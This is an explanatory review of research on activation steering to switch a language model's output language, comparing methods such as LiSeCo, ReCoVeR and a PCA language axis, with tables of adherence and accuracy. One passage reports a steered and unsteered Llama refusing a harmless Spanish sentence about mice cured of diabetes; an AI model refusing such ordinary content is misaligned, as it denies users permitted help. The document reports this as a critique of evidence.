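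For the main experiment, the researchers used eight other models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to EuroLLM 9B, and added Chinese as a fourth language, which gave 12 ordered pairs. With 1,512 test stories per pair, each method had to produce 18,144 endings for each model.

They kept the mean difference at strength 1 and used separate training stories to choose its layer for each model. For LiSeCo, they intervened at every layer after the initial embedding and tested both the best threshold for each model and a single threshold for all eight. The training stories didn't include Chinese, so the Chinese results also show whether these settings work for a new language.

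### Results by model

On five of the eight models, LiSeCo had a higher joint score than the mean difference, even with the shared threshold.

| Models | Method with the higher joint score |
|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Tiny Aya Base | LiSeCo |
| Qwen 3 8B | No clear difference |
| EuroLLM 9B, Gemma 3 1B | Mean difference |

The shared threshold was 0.99999999, the strictest tested. It was also the best individual choice for every model except the two Llamas, which did better with 0.99999 and 0.999999. Tiny differences between these thresholds change the push noticeably. In the example with w = (3, 4), the push is 3.30 at 0.99999, 3.76 at 0.999999 and 4.68 at 0.99999999. Since most models did best at the strictest threshold tested, an even stricter one might have improved their scores.

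LiSeCo's main practical advantage is that it needs little tuning. Someone steering a new model could start with the shared threshold at every layer, whereas the mean difference requires a search for a good layer. LiSeCo does require training a classifier at each layer, but 997 sentence pairs were enough.

The results are weaker evidence that LiSeCo will usually win on other models. It won on five models, lost on two and tied on one. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each model, one or the other would win at least five of the seven models without a tie about 45% of the time. Also, two of the five wins were on closely related Llama models.

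The results also do not show that an adaptive push is better than a fixed one, because LiSeCo differs from the mean difference in its direction, the length of its push and the number of layers it modifies. Michaelov and colleagues did not test pushing along the mean difference while adapting the length of the push to the activation, which would have helped to separate these effects.

Scores also varied widely between language pairs, which the averages don't show. When the target was Hindi, the mean difference did better than LiSeCo on Qwen 3 but worse on the Llama models. On EuroLLM, LiSeCo worked only for switches into English and from English to Spanish. Gemma 3 showed a similar but less extreme pattern.

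Michaelov and colleagues describe their results as some of the first quantitative evidence that steering alone can change the output language while preserving grammar and meaning. The evidence for grammar is reasonably direct, within the limits of the n-gram test. The evidence for meaning depends on how far the pass rate among successfully switched endings exceeds 50%, which a comparison of joint scores doesn't establish.

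### Why English was the easiest target

LiSeCo could switch all eight models into English, but it did poorly at switching EuroLLM and Gemma 3 from English into other languages. These were also the two models where it did worse than the mean difference. Since LiSeCo worked for English targets, most of the mean difference's lead probably came from the other target languages. If so, both models can write those languages when steered, and the failure has more to do with LiSeCo's direction than with the models' abilities.

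Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from using a two-language classifier in a model that knows many languages. A classifier trained on English and Spanish divides the whole activation space in two, so every other language falls on one side or the other. Pushing activations to the Spanish side may just move them away from English, and the model could end up writing French. English is usually the main training language and may occupy a larger part of the space, so a boundary between English and all other languages might be easier to find.

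Cheng and Amo Alonso trained classifiers on parallel English and Spanish sentences, then used LiSeCo to make three models continue English text in Spanish. The table gives the average probability that a separate language identifier assigned to Spanish.

| English text | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training sentences | 98.7% | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Poems | 98.7% | 98.9% | 81.6% |
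| European Parliament proceedings | 98.6% | 98.6% | 60.7% |
| Computer code | 88.9% | 93.1% | 28.7% |

When Gemma failed to write in Spanish, it often wrote in French, Portuguese or another Romance language, so the method had still moved it away from English as intended. Llama and Mistral had the same kind of two-language classifier and mostly wrote in Spanish, so the classifier's design can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 2 2B is also a different model in the Gemma family from the one Michaelov and colleagues tested.

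Another possibility is that a model defaults to English when something disturbs it. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), researchers steered a model's formality in nine languages without trying to change the language. About 10% of the outputs switched language anyway, most of them to English. If the models in the story experiment behave similarly, a high score for English targets partly reflects this default. Steering from Hindi to English would then only need to move the model away from Hindi, while steering from English to Hindi would have to specify Hindi.

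Counting the failed endings by language would help distinguish the two explanations. If the two-language boundary causes the failures, failed switches from English to Hindi should often end in a third language. If English is the default, they should mostly stay in English or return to it after a few words.

Michaelov and colleagues also offer a more general explanation, that an accurate classifier may have found a boundary the model doesn't use to determine its output language. Cheng and Amo Alonso's classifiers identified English and Spanish with nearly 100% accuracy in the middle layers. This shows that the activations contain information about the language, but not that changing this particular information will change what the model writes.

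Such a mistake is easy to make because each training sentence is in a single language, so the language the model has just read is always the language it should write next. A classifier can be perfectly accurate by detecting either one. In the story experiment the two differ, because the model has read English and has to write Hindi. If the classifier mainly detects what the model has read, LiSeCo may change the model's record of the story's language and leave the choice of the next word largely unchanged.

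The mean difference comes from the same sentences and has the same ambiguity, but it includes every direction in which the averages differ. A classifier gives the most weight to the directions that distinguish the languages most reliably. If those directions mainly reflect the input language, the mean difference would still include some of the directions that determine the output language. This would explain how the mean difference could succeed on EuroLLM where LiSeCo failed.

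LiSeCo is useful for detecting this problem because it guarantees that the classifier labels the steered activation as Hindi. A failure therefore can't be due to too weak a push, as it could be with a fixed vector. Michaelov and colleagues apply LiSeCo at every layer, including the last, whose activation the model uses to score the next word. If the output is still English, the classifier's boundary in that layer can't be the one that separates English words from Hindi words in the model's scores.

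A classifier trained on more languages might keep the model from drifting into French, but it would not separate the language the model has read from the language it is about to write. To do that, the researchers could give the model the same English story twice, asking once for an English ending and once for a Hindi one. On stories where the model follows both instructions, the language it has read would be almost the same, so a classifier would have to rely on the language the model is about to write.

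## Which layers work, and tests with random and removed directions

Researchers usually add an ordinary language vector at a single layer, but they disagree about which layer works best. Some get good results near the start of the model, and others mainly in its last third. Much of the disagreement may come from how they measure the size of the vector they add.

### Sweeps over layers and strengths

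*CLaS-Bench* tested a range of layers and strengths on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, with every vector scaled to length one. In the early layers, a strength of 1 was enough to bring the overall score above 80. Later layers needed higher strengths, and a strength of 5 worked best at around layer 20. High strengths made the answers much less coherent when applied in the early layers, but had little effect on coherence in the later ones. The paper suggests that later layers encode language in a more modular way, so changing it there disrupts other information less.

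The languages became more distinct deeper in the network. The cosine similarity between different languages' vectors fell steadily and was lowest in layers 22 to 32, and neurons active mainly for one language were most common in layers 24 to 28. The best layer for steering comes slightly before both ranges, perhaps because the model needs a few more layers to turn a shifted activation into fluent text. On Aya-Expanse-8B, the languages were also most distinct in the later layers, but steering worked best at layer 4.

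Michaelov and colleagues ran their full sweep on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They did not scale the vectors, and they tried strengths from 0.5 to 8. The mean difference worked best with a strength of 1 at a single layer in the final third of the model. LiSeCo, which pushes each activation just far enough to satisfy a classifier, worked best at all or most of the layers.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, got nearly the opposite result. They steered two Llama and two Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to answer English questions in nine other languages. They scaled the vectors to length one and tested four layers in each model. Steering worked better in the earlier layers, and at the latest layer tested, the scores were close to zero in all four models at every strength tested.

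### How scaling changes the answer

These results need not conflict, because the same strength can mean very different things at different depths. Suppose the language means are 0.5 apart in an early layer and 8 apart in a late one. (These numbers are invented.)

| Push | Early layer, gap of 0.5 | Late layer, gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled vector, strength 1 | Twice the gap | One eighth of the gap |
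| Scaled vector, strength 5 | Ten times the gap | Five eighths of the gap |
| Unscaled vector, strength 1 | The whole gap | The whole gap |

With scaled vectors, a strength of 1 would be more than enough in the early layer and far too little in the late one. A strength of 5 would cover most of the late gap but overshoot the early one tenfold, which could easily produce incoherent text. *CLaS-Bench* shows this pattern. It could also explain why Kang and colleagues failed at their latest layers, if the gap there was much larger than the highest strength they tried could cover. An unscaled vector grows with the gap, so a strength of 1 can work in late layers too.

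The gap between languages may well grow with depth, but this is an inference from measurements that didn't compare languages. The closest evidence is from *Angular Steering* (2025), which found that the length of activations grew exponentially with depth in every model tested, and that activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved further apart.

Adding a vector of a given length would have less effect on a longer activation even if the gap between languages stayed constant, because Llama and Qwen layers rescale each activation to a standard size before processing it. For example, adding a vector of length 5 changes an activation of length 10 much more than one of length 100.

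The same problem affects comparisons between models. Kang and colleagues used strengths from 1 to 8 for Llama and from 10 to 80 for Qwen, because the original vectors had very different lengths in the two families. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes stating strength as a fraction of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d

Here d is a direction of length one and ‖h‖ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. With c = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation in any layer of any model. This makes the size of the disturbance comparable across layers and models, though not the distance to the target language. A sweep would ideally report both.

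LiSeCo works best when applied at nearly all layers, which fits this account because its pushes are automatically larger where the languages are further apart. Its results therefore provide little evidence about which single layer is best for a fixed vector.

But scaling can't fully explain why Michaelov and colleagues found that late layers worked best, because an unscaled vector with a strength of 1 closes the gap at every layer. They shifted only the last token, so the layers above could still draw on the rest of the story in its original language. After an early shift, more layers can do this, which may make it easier for the model to return to that language.

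### A language axis in two small models

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) measured steering strength relative to the gap between languages at each layer. The experiments used Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers), and produced more than 1.26 million outputs across several prompt formats and a wide range of strengths.

To find a direction for each layer, Srivastav ran 20,000 pairs of translated sentences from United Nations documents through the model and pooled the activations for the two languages. Srivastav then used principal component analysis to find the 150 directions along which the pooled activations varied most, and chose the one that best separated the languages. Separation was measured by the distance between the languages' averages relative to the spread within each language. Pooling makes the difference between the two languages part of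 the variation, which does not happen in *CLaS-Bench* because it computed principal components from one language at a time.

The push is

h′ = h + αΔd

where d is the chosen direction, scaled to length one, Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it, and α is the strength. At α = 1, the push closes the gap along this one axis. It's the part of the ordinary language vector that lies along d, without the rest. The best settings used strengths of 2 or 3, as in multilingual BERT, and the overshoot may partly compensate for what the axis leaves out.

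The prompts were FLORES sentences, 500 for English and Chinese and 100 for English and Spanish. They were statements from news-like text, so the model usually responded by commenting on them. Adherence to Chinese was the share of output characters that were Chinese, and adherence to Spanish was the probability that a language identifier assigned to Spanish.

| Switch | Layers that worked in Qwen (of 24) | Layers that worked in Llama (of 16) |
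|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 17 to 23 | 4 to 6 and 11 to 16 |
| Chinese to English | Middle and later layers | Middle and later layers |
| English to Spanish | 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 | 4 to 10 and 14 to 16 |
| Spanish to English | 12 to 17 | A narrower range of strengths and layers |

Steering at layer 17 with a strength of 3 made Qwen's answers to English prompts 94.9% Chinese, up from 0% without steering. The same layer and strength gave Spanish an average probability of 100%. In the other direction, steering at layer 18 with a strength of 2 reduced the Chinese share of answers to Chinese prompts from 89.0% to 0.3%.

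The best layers depend on the model, the pair of languages and the direction of the switch. With the same method, Qwen switched from English to Spanish at layers 5 to 7 but was hard to switch from English to Chinese at those layers. A layer sweep on one pair of languages is therefore a poor guide to another, and an average over many pairs can hide layers that work well for some of them.

Switching from English to Chinese was especially hard at layer 12 of Qwen. At a strength of 3, the answer to one English prompt stayed entirely in English. Srivastav suggests that the model moves from language-neutral concepts to language-specific wording at this depth, and that intervening at this transition disrupts both. Switching from Chinese to English didn't have this problem, which Srivastav attributes to English being the model's default. Schut and colleagues also found that the choice of layer mattered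 least for English vectors.

Neither part of this explanation has been tested directly, and Llama showed no such resistance. Another possible explanation is that the difference between English and Chinese is spread over several principal components at layer 12. If so, a push along only one of them would change only part of what distinguishes the languages, which could be enough for the easier switch into English but too little for the switch into Chinese. Repeating the experiment with the full mean difference would help distinguish these explanations.

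### The last layer

The last layer was the most sensitive in both models. Steering at any nonzero strength at layer 24 of Qwen produced almost entirely Chinese text, but Srivastav reports that the output there collapsed into repetition.

This collapse probably depends on strength. The paper's table of high-quality settings includes a push of half the gap at layer 24. Its output was 98.1% Chinese and slightly less repetitive than that from layer 17 at a strength of 3. The sample is ordinary Chinese that asks for more detail about the statement in the prompt.

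A strong push would be riskier at the last layer because, apart from a final rescaling, the model turns that layer's activation directly into scores for the next token. A constant push there favours the same tokens at every step, regardless of context. When the push is added in an earlier layer, later layers can still combine it with the context.

A half-strength push at the last layer was enough to switch a small Qwen model's language, so late layers can work. Kang and colleagues may have failed at late layers only because their pushes were too weak, although they used other models and computed their vectors differently.

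### Changes in the answers

Srivastav says the output in the workable layers is fluent and preserves meaning. The evidence that it preserves meaning consists of sample outputs, and several of them don't support the claim.

One Chinese prompt is about the Swedish Academy giving up its attempts to reach Bob Dylan after awarding him the Nobel Prize. Without steering, Qwen's answer confirms that Dylan won the prize in 2016 but denies that the Academy stopped trying to contact him. With steering towards English at layer 18, the answer is in English, as intended, but contains the false claim that Dylan "was never awarded" the prize.

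Another prompt quotes a diabetes researcher. The unsteered answer starts to discuss the researcher's statement, while the Spanish one has a line about hoping the information is useful and a question about what the user wants to know. The Spanish answer is a reasonable reply to an unclear prompt, but it isn't a translation of the unsteered one.

Srivastav also concludes from one of Llama's refusals that steering leaves the model's safety behaviour intact. Without steering, Llama refuses to help with a harmless Spanish sentence about mice that no longer have diabetes. When steered towards English at layer 5, it still refuses, but now mentions the abuse of children. With weaker steering at layer 9, it asks for more context instead. One preserved refusal is weak evidence, especially since another setting removed the refusal for the same prompt.

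Some of these changes may have little to do with the vector. Small models make factual errors, and Qwen might have given the wrong answer about Dylan if asked in English. A fairer comparison would include the model's unsteered answer to the English version of the prompt. Without it, the samples show that the steered text is often fluent and on a related topic, but they don't show that steering preserved the content.

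### Pushing in a random direction

A large enough change to an activation might switch the language just by disturbing the model. To test this, Srivastav replaced pushes along the language axis with pushes of the same length in random directions. The table shows the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's output with pushes at layer 18, using a strength of 5 for English to Chinese.

| Switch | Language axis | Random direction |
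|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese to English | 0.1% | 86.6% |

The random pushes had almost no effect. In the second row, the output stayed close to the 89.0% Chinese of the unsteered model.

Random directions work as a control because they hardly overlap with the language axis. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.022. A random push of strength 5 therefore moves the activation along the language axis by about 0.11 of the gap between the languages, with equal probability in either direction.

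This is strong evidence that the direction matters, particularly for English to Chinese, since a fallback to English wouldn't produce Chinese. The result is less clear in Llama, where random pushes at late layers also caused some drift in the output language. Any effect of the language axis in those layers has to be compared with this drift.

A random direction is still a fairly weak control. Activations vary a lot along some directions but very little along most, and a random push lies mostly along the low-variation directions, where it may have little effect on later layers. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found evidence of this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to identify the language of maths problems in 11 languages, then removed ten directions from the activations and retested the same classifiers.

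At the selected middle layers, removing ten random directions left accuracy at 100%, while removing ten language directions reduced it to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three of the models. But removing the ten directions of greatest variation, found without language labels, also reduced accuracy substantially in those models. A comparison with random directions alone would therefore have overstated how special the language directions were.

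That experiment suggests a stricter control for steering. Researchers could push just as hard along a direction in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to language, such as the difference between two topics. If the output language still didn't change, the case for the language axis would be stronger. The experiment itself only measured a classifier's accuracy after removing directions, so it doesn't show that pushing along any high-variation direction would make Qwen write Chinese.

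### Removing the language direction

Adding a vector tests whether a direction can change the output language. Ablation, which removes the component of an activation along a direction, tests whether the model needs that component. Srivastav used the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

where μ is the average activation over both languages. It leaves everything perpendicular to the axis unchanged and gives every activation the same position along the axis.

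In Qwen, ablation at the early and middle layers had no visible effect on answers to Chinese prompts, which remained 89.0% Chinese. At layer 24, it reduced the Chinese share to 17.6%. In Llama, ablation at the last layer reduced it from 93.4% to 26%. Srivastav concludes that both models default to English and need an active signal in the late layers to write in any other language.

The formula gives a reason to doubt this. The average μ is taken over equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so it lies halfway between the two language means on the axis. Ablating a Chinese activation therefore moves it halfway towards English. In the earlier example with two numbers per token, "chien" at (−2, 5) would move to (0, 5), the same place a half-strength push towards English would put it. If the model switches to English after ablation, the cause may just be ordinary steering.

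The other half-strength push at layer 24 is evidence against an English default. Moving half the gap from English should also end near the midpoint, on average, so a model that wrote English whenever the language signal was neutral should have stayed in English. Instead, the push produced 98.1% Chinese. This may be because activations have different positions on the axis when the model writes an answer than they do for United Nations sentences, in which case the calculated midpoint isn't neutral for the model's own answers.

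A better test would remove an axis between Chinese and Spanish. Neither end is English, so if the model then answered Chinese prompts in English, the natural explanation would be that it falls back to English. Finding the effect at a layer other than the last would also help, because the last layer is the most prone to collapse, and counting Chinese characters can't distinguish fluent English from repetitive text in Latin letters.

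Most of the accidental language switches in the formality experiment were to English, which is also evidence for a fallback. *When Less Language is More* (2025) removed several language directions from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and in a two-dimensional plot of a middle layer, the other languages moved towards English. But some convergence is inevitable because the operation removes what sets the languages apart, so the plot is weaker evidence for a fallback than the accidental switches.

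### How much language remains after removal

Srivastav found that removing a single axis often didn't suppress the original language, especially when it was Spanish, and suggests that models encode language redundantly. Punglia and colleagues' results support this. After removing ten language directions, they trained new classifiers on the altered activations. The classifiers identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy at every depth and setting tested.

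The old classifiers failed because ablation removed the numbers they relied on, but the rest of the activation still contained enough information to identify the language. This would explain why Qwen kept answering in Chinese after ablation in the early and middle layers. The later layers could use the remaining information, though the classifier results don't show that they did.

Removing more directions can change the output language. Punglia and colleagues altered Qwen2.5-7B while it answered maths problems, using a scheme designed to weaken language directions in the middle layers and amplify them near the output. With ten directions at half strength, the share of answers in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. With one direction at full strength, the share was 99.3%. The number of directions seems to matter more than the strength in this comparison, though the two settings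 differ in both.

In a more selective test, *LangFIR* removed two directions associated with a language from Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time, and measured how well the model predicted text. Removing the directions for Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese mainly harmed prediction in that language. The effect was marked in the late layers, though weaker for Chinese. This is better evidence that the model uses such directions than a change in output language alone, because a general disturbance should have harmed the other languages too.

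### Predicting the layer in advance

Sweeps are slow, especially if the best layer depends on the pair of languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes a way to choose layers without generating any text. The researchers reasoned that steering needs both structure that the languages share, which keeps the output fluent, and differences between the languages, which let the vector select one of them. They therefore looked for layers that balance the two.

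At each layer, they computed a vector for every language by subtracting the mean of all the other languages from its own mean. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of vectors and arranged the results in a matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_N for N languages, measure how much of the variation among the vectors lies along each of N independent directions. The two scores are

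alignment = (largest eigenvalue) / (sum of all eigenvalues)

separability = 1 − alignment

The rule selects layers where both are about 0.5. The researchers call this threshold a working definition of balance and acknowledge that another value might work better.

The alignment score doesn't quite measure what its name suggests. In the earlier example with English, French and German, the one-against-the-rest vectors had language numbers of 1.5, −4.5 and 3. All three lie on one line, so alignment is 1 and separability is 0, even though French points the opposite way from the other two. Vectors of this kind can never all point the same way, because they add up to zero when the languages have equal weight. (With unequal weights, a weighted sum is zero, and the same conclusion follows.)

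High alignment therefore means that the languages differ mostly along a single contrast, with some on each side. It isn't direct evidence of shared meaning or grammar. The rule may still be a useful predictor, but that would not confirm the researchers' explanation for it.

The rule selected layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B. To test these choices, the researchers told the models to translate English sentences into one language and steered the output towards another. They applied the shift through sparse autoencoders they had trained on text in 21 languages. The table shows the results averaged over all mismatched language pairs. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, and higher is better.

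| Model and layer | Selected by the rule | Adherence | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 6 | No | 54.2% | 39.8 |
| Llama, 13 | Yes | 58.2% | 66.3 |
| Llama, 15 | Yes | 57.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama, 19 | No | 24.1% | 68.7 |
| Llama, 25 | No | 0.1% | 11.3 |
| Gemma, 6 | No | 0.0% | 4.1 |
| Gemma, 14 | Yes | 54.4% | 73.6 |
| Gemma, 23 | Yes | 24.3% | 58.2 |
| Gemma, 32 | No | 17.1% | 47.4 |
| Gemma, 40 | No | 0.0% | 9.3 |

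The selected layers gave the best combination of adherence and quality in both models. Layer 15 of Llama and layer 14 of Gemma clearly worked well. Layer 23 of Gemma came second among the layers tested, but its adherence was less than half that of layer 14, so the rule doesn't show which of the layers it selects will work well.

The test is also small. The researchers tried five layers in each model, including two that the rule had selected. Two layers picked at random from the five would include the one with the best COMET score 40% of the time in a given model, and 16% of the time in both models. Choosing a layer somewhat before the middle would also have worked.

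An earlier layer was often better on adherence alone. When Llama summarised articles, adherence was 78.7% at layer 6, 66.3% at layer 13 and 30.5% at layer 15. With Gemma-Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma, adherence in translation was 74.4% at layer 6 and 45.0% at layer 14, although quality was better at layer 14. With the same set, layer 23 did worse than layer 32 on both measures. The rule seems to be better at finding layers that preserve quality than at finding layers that switch the language most reliably.

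The researchers used one strength for every layer of a model, 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, and didn't scale the vectors, so a layer that failed might have worked with a different strength. *CLaS-Bench* reached 83.5% adherence with the ordinary language vector at layer 20 of instruction-tuned Llama, while the autoencoder method reached 24.1% at layer 19. The tasks were different, but a gap this large suggests that the best layer depends on the method as well as the model.

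The rule also did well at predicting failure. In LLaMA-Scope, a publicly available set of autoencoders for Llama, separability was low at every depth and the rule found no suitable layer. Steering with this set never produced more than 2.4% adherence in translation. Low separability would explain this, because if all the language vectors lie close to one line, adding any of them mostly moves the activation towards one end or the other, which isn't enough to select one language out of 21.

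## Tasks with a right answer: how much skill survives the switch

A judge that scores relevance can give full marks to an answer that is on topic but false, such as Qwen's answer that Bob Dylan never received the Nobel Prize. Maths problems and factual questions have right answers, so accuracy on them should fall if the switch damages the content.

Accuracy also matters for the main practical use of language vectors, reducing language confusion. Sterz and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o was told to answer in Portuguese and wrote only 88% of its lines in Portuguese. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examines the points where Qwen3-8B was at risk of changing language. A token from the wrong language ranked first 57% of the time, but the top three included one from the right language 99% of the time, so a small change to the activations might be enough to keep the model in the right language.

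Some language mixing is useful, however. *TLPO* (2026) warns that English words often keep an answer precise, so training a model to avoid all of them can lower its accuracy.

### How ReCoVeR applies its vectors

ReCoVeR starts from each language's mean minus the grand mean, written r here. If the question and the answer should be in the same language, it adds the target's vector:

h′ = h + c × r_target / ‖r_target‖

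If they should be in different languages, it also subtracts the source's vector:

h′ = h + c × (r_target − r_source) / ‖r_target − r_source‖

Both formulas scale the vector to length one before multiplying it by the strength c. The method applies the shift after every layer and to every token except the first, so the shift affects both how the model processes the prompt and how it generates the answer.

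In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct which language to use and added a language vector at one middle layer to the prompt tokens, the generated tokens, or both. Without the vector, 57.7% of lines were in the requested language. This rose to 77.7% with the vector added only to the prompt, 82.4% with it added only to the generated tokens, and 85.3% with both.

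ReCoVeR can also rescale each activation to its original length after the shift, as Leino and Karlgren did, but this can shrink content that the shift left unchanged. Suppose an activation of length 5 is (3, 4), with language as the first number and content as the second. Adding 2 to the language number gives (5, 4), with a length of 6.4. Restoring the original length gives about (3.9, 3.1), so the content number falls from 4 to 3.1. Sterz and colleagues used rescaling in every setting of the fixed method except for Gemma with cross-language prompts.

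The trained version, ReCoVeR+, adds a correction to the fixed shift. It joins the activation and the two language vectors into one list, compresses the list to 32 numbers, and expands those into a correction of the same length as the activation. The researchers trained it on 4,400 prompts and answers, which GPT-4o had translated into a mix of 18 languages.

ReCoVeR+ subtracts only 0.9 times the source vector, so the same formula works whether the source and target languages are the same or different. When they are the same, the subtraction leaves 0.1r, and scaling that to length one restores the full source-free vector.

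### Adherence and accuracy

Sterz and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The first of their three benchmarks, the Language Confusion Benchmark, measures only language adherence, the share of lines in the requested language. When English prompts asked for another language, the fixed method raised adherence from 91.0% to 97.9% for Llama, from 92.3% to 95.2% for Qwen and from 81.8% to 94.5% for Gemma.

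The second benchmark, MultiQ, consists of factual questions. GPT-4o marks the answers, and a correct answer counts only if it is in the requested language. The table includes LSI, an earlier steering method that uses classifiers to select language-sensitive numbers in the activations. Each cell gives adherence, then accuracy.

| Model and method | Answer in the question's language | Answer in another language |
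|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsteered | 94.5%, 64.4% | 33.1%, 16.6% |
| Llama, LSI | 95.7%, 52.8% | 33.4%, 13.8% |
| Llama, ReCoVeR | 93.8%, 61.3% | 93.7%, 25.4% |
| Llama, ReCoVeR+ | 95.8%, 62.1% | 91.4%, 40.6% |
| Qwen, unsteered | 90.7%, 61.8% | 58.0%, 27.8% |
| Qwen, LSI | 92.7%, 51.0% | 53.4%, 23.8% |
| Qwen, ReCoVeR | 92.0%, 62.7% | 88.1%, 32.1% |
| Qwen, ReCoVeR+ | 93.2%, 66.5% | 90.9%, 32.3% |
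| Gemma, unsteered | 91.8%, 38.5% | 35.7%, 17.9% |
| Gemma, LSI | 93.5%, 34.8% | 41.0%, 14.3% |
| Gemma, ReCoVeR | 91.6%, 38.3% | 76.1%, 27.4% |
| Gemma, ReCoVeR+ | 92.9%, 47.4% | 83.0%, 29.4% |

The models rarely confused languages on same-language questions, so there was little to correct. ReCoVeR mostly preserved accuracy, though Llama lost about three points with the fixed version and two with the trained one. LSI lowered accuracy by four to twelve points. Sterz and colleagues suspect that changing only some of an activation's numbers produces combinations the later layers don't normally receive.

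The cross-language questions were in seven languages other than English, and the unsteered models usually did not follow the instruction to change language. LSI hardly helped, probably because it is designed to stop models from reverting to English, while these models tended to stay in the language of the question.

ReCoVeR greatly improved language adherence but raised accuracy much less. Some of the accuracy gain is automatic, because correct answers that were in the wrong language start to count once the model switches. With the fixed version, Llama's adherence almost tripled, while its accuracy rose by only about half.

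English answers from Qwen and Gemma show more clearly how much steering reduces accuracy, because these models already followed the instruction to answer in English. Adherence without steering was 94.8% for Qwen and 98.1% for Gemma, and ReCoVeR barely changed it. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.9% for Qwen and from 48.8% to 48.3% for Gemma, so the fixed vector reduced accuracy only slightly when the model would have used the right language anyway.

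In one published example, Llama was asked in German to name the star closest to Earth and to answer in French. Without steering, it answered in German and named Proxima Centauri. With ReCoVeR, it answered in French and correctly named the Sun, but the French was clumsy.

The third benchmark, CrossSum, tests summarizing an article in a different language. The fixed version raised Llama's average adherence from 49.8% to 96.0%. For English articles with Spanish summaries, Llama always wrote in Spanish with or without ReCoVeR, and word overlap with the reference summaries stayed at 0.29. For Spanish articles with French summaries, adherence rose from zero to 100% and overlap from 0.17 to 0.23. Much of that gain in overlap could come from just writing in French, since the reference summaries are in French.

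Training improved adherence for languages outside the training set, but sometimes lowered accuracy. When Gemma answered in Basque, ReCoVeR+, the trained version, raised adherence from the fixed version's 53.5% to 58.5% but halved accuracy from 15.2% to 7.6%.

### Multiple-choice tests of knowledge

Sterz and colleagues also tested Llama in five languages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In each language, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the unsteered model's. This is good evidence that ReCoVeR can leave knowledge intact, but the test is undemanding because the model had to output only its chosen option, and the steering strength they list for Llama on same-language prompts is just 0.05.

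Stronger interventions can do more harm. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models on MMLU and three other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with constant-strength steering at every layer, and 68.1% when a small trained function set the strength from the current activation. These averages don't separate language vectors from vectors for behaviours such as humour, so switching language alone could reduce accuracy by more or less.

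### Helping a model use English examples

Kirtane and Huang put six worked examples in English before a question in another language to test whether language vectors could improve accuracy.

The researchers computed each vector from parallel question-answer pairs. They joined six pairs into one text, ran its English and target-language versions through the model, and took the difference between their average activations. In the maths tasks, both versions contained the same English reasoning, so only the questions changed language. They added the vector at one layer, without scaling it to length one. They tried adding it to the examples, the question, the boundary between them or the whole prompt, and adding it to the examples worked best on average.

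In the maths tasks, the model reasons in English and gives a number as its answer. In XNLI, a test of natural-language inference, it outputs one of three English labels. The experiment doesn't switch the output language, so the results show whether a language vector helps or harms the processing of a prompt, not whether a skill survives such a switch.

The table gives average accuracy without and with steering on XNLI and on two sets of maths problems, MGSM and MSVAMP.

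| Model | MGSM | MSVAMP | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0%, 65.9% | 65.8%, 68.6% | 61.4%, 64.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.0%, 71.8% | 75.2%, 76.7% | 74.8%, 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.6%, 84.2% | 82.1%, 83.9% | 72.7%, 74.7% |

All nine averages rose. On MGSM, Llama's largest gains were for Galician and Swahili (9.5 points each), followed by German and French (8.3 points each). Spanish fell by 1.2 points, or one question out of 84. Replacing the English examples with examples in the question's language worked better still, averaging 68.2%.

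Steering caused few losses partly because Kirtane and Huang chose the layer, strength and position for each language using a separate set of questions. If no setting helped on those questions, they left the model unsteered, which is why Japanese shows no change on MGSM. When they used one setting for all languages, Llama averaged 63.0% on MGSM, and its gain was less than half as large as with separate settings.

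Random vectors and vectors for distant languages also raised accuracy. On MGSM, they gave Llama less than a third of the gain from the question's own language vector. On XNLI, however, random vectors of length one raised Llama's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about two thirds of the gain from the language vectors. Kirtane and Huang point out that a search over many settings can find one where even a random direction helps. The MGSM results are therefore much better evidence of a language-specific benefit than the XNLI results.

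Part of the benefit also seems to depend on computing the vector from text that resembles the task. Vectors from single question-answer pairs did almost as well as those from six. Vectors from FLORES, which many switching experiments use, raised Llama's MGSM average by only one point and lowered its XNLI average from 61.4% to 58.9%, so a vector that switches language well might do little for reasoning.

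### Writing training data for low-resource languages

A language vector could also be useful if it helps a model write training data for another system. Cegin and colleagues had two Llama and two Gemma models write labelled text in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Javanese. Each dataset had either 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, or 20 encyclopedia-style sentences on each given topic. They trained XLM-R on each dataset to classify text, then tested it on text written by people.

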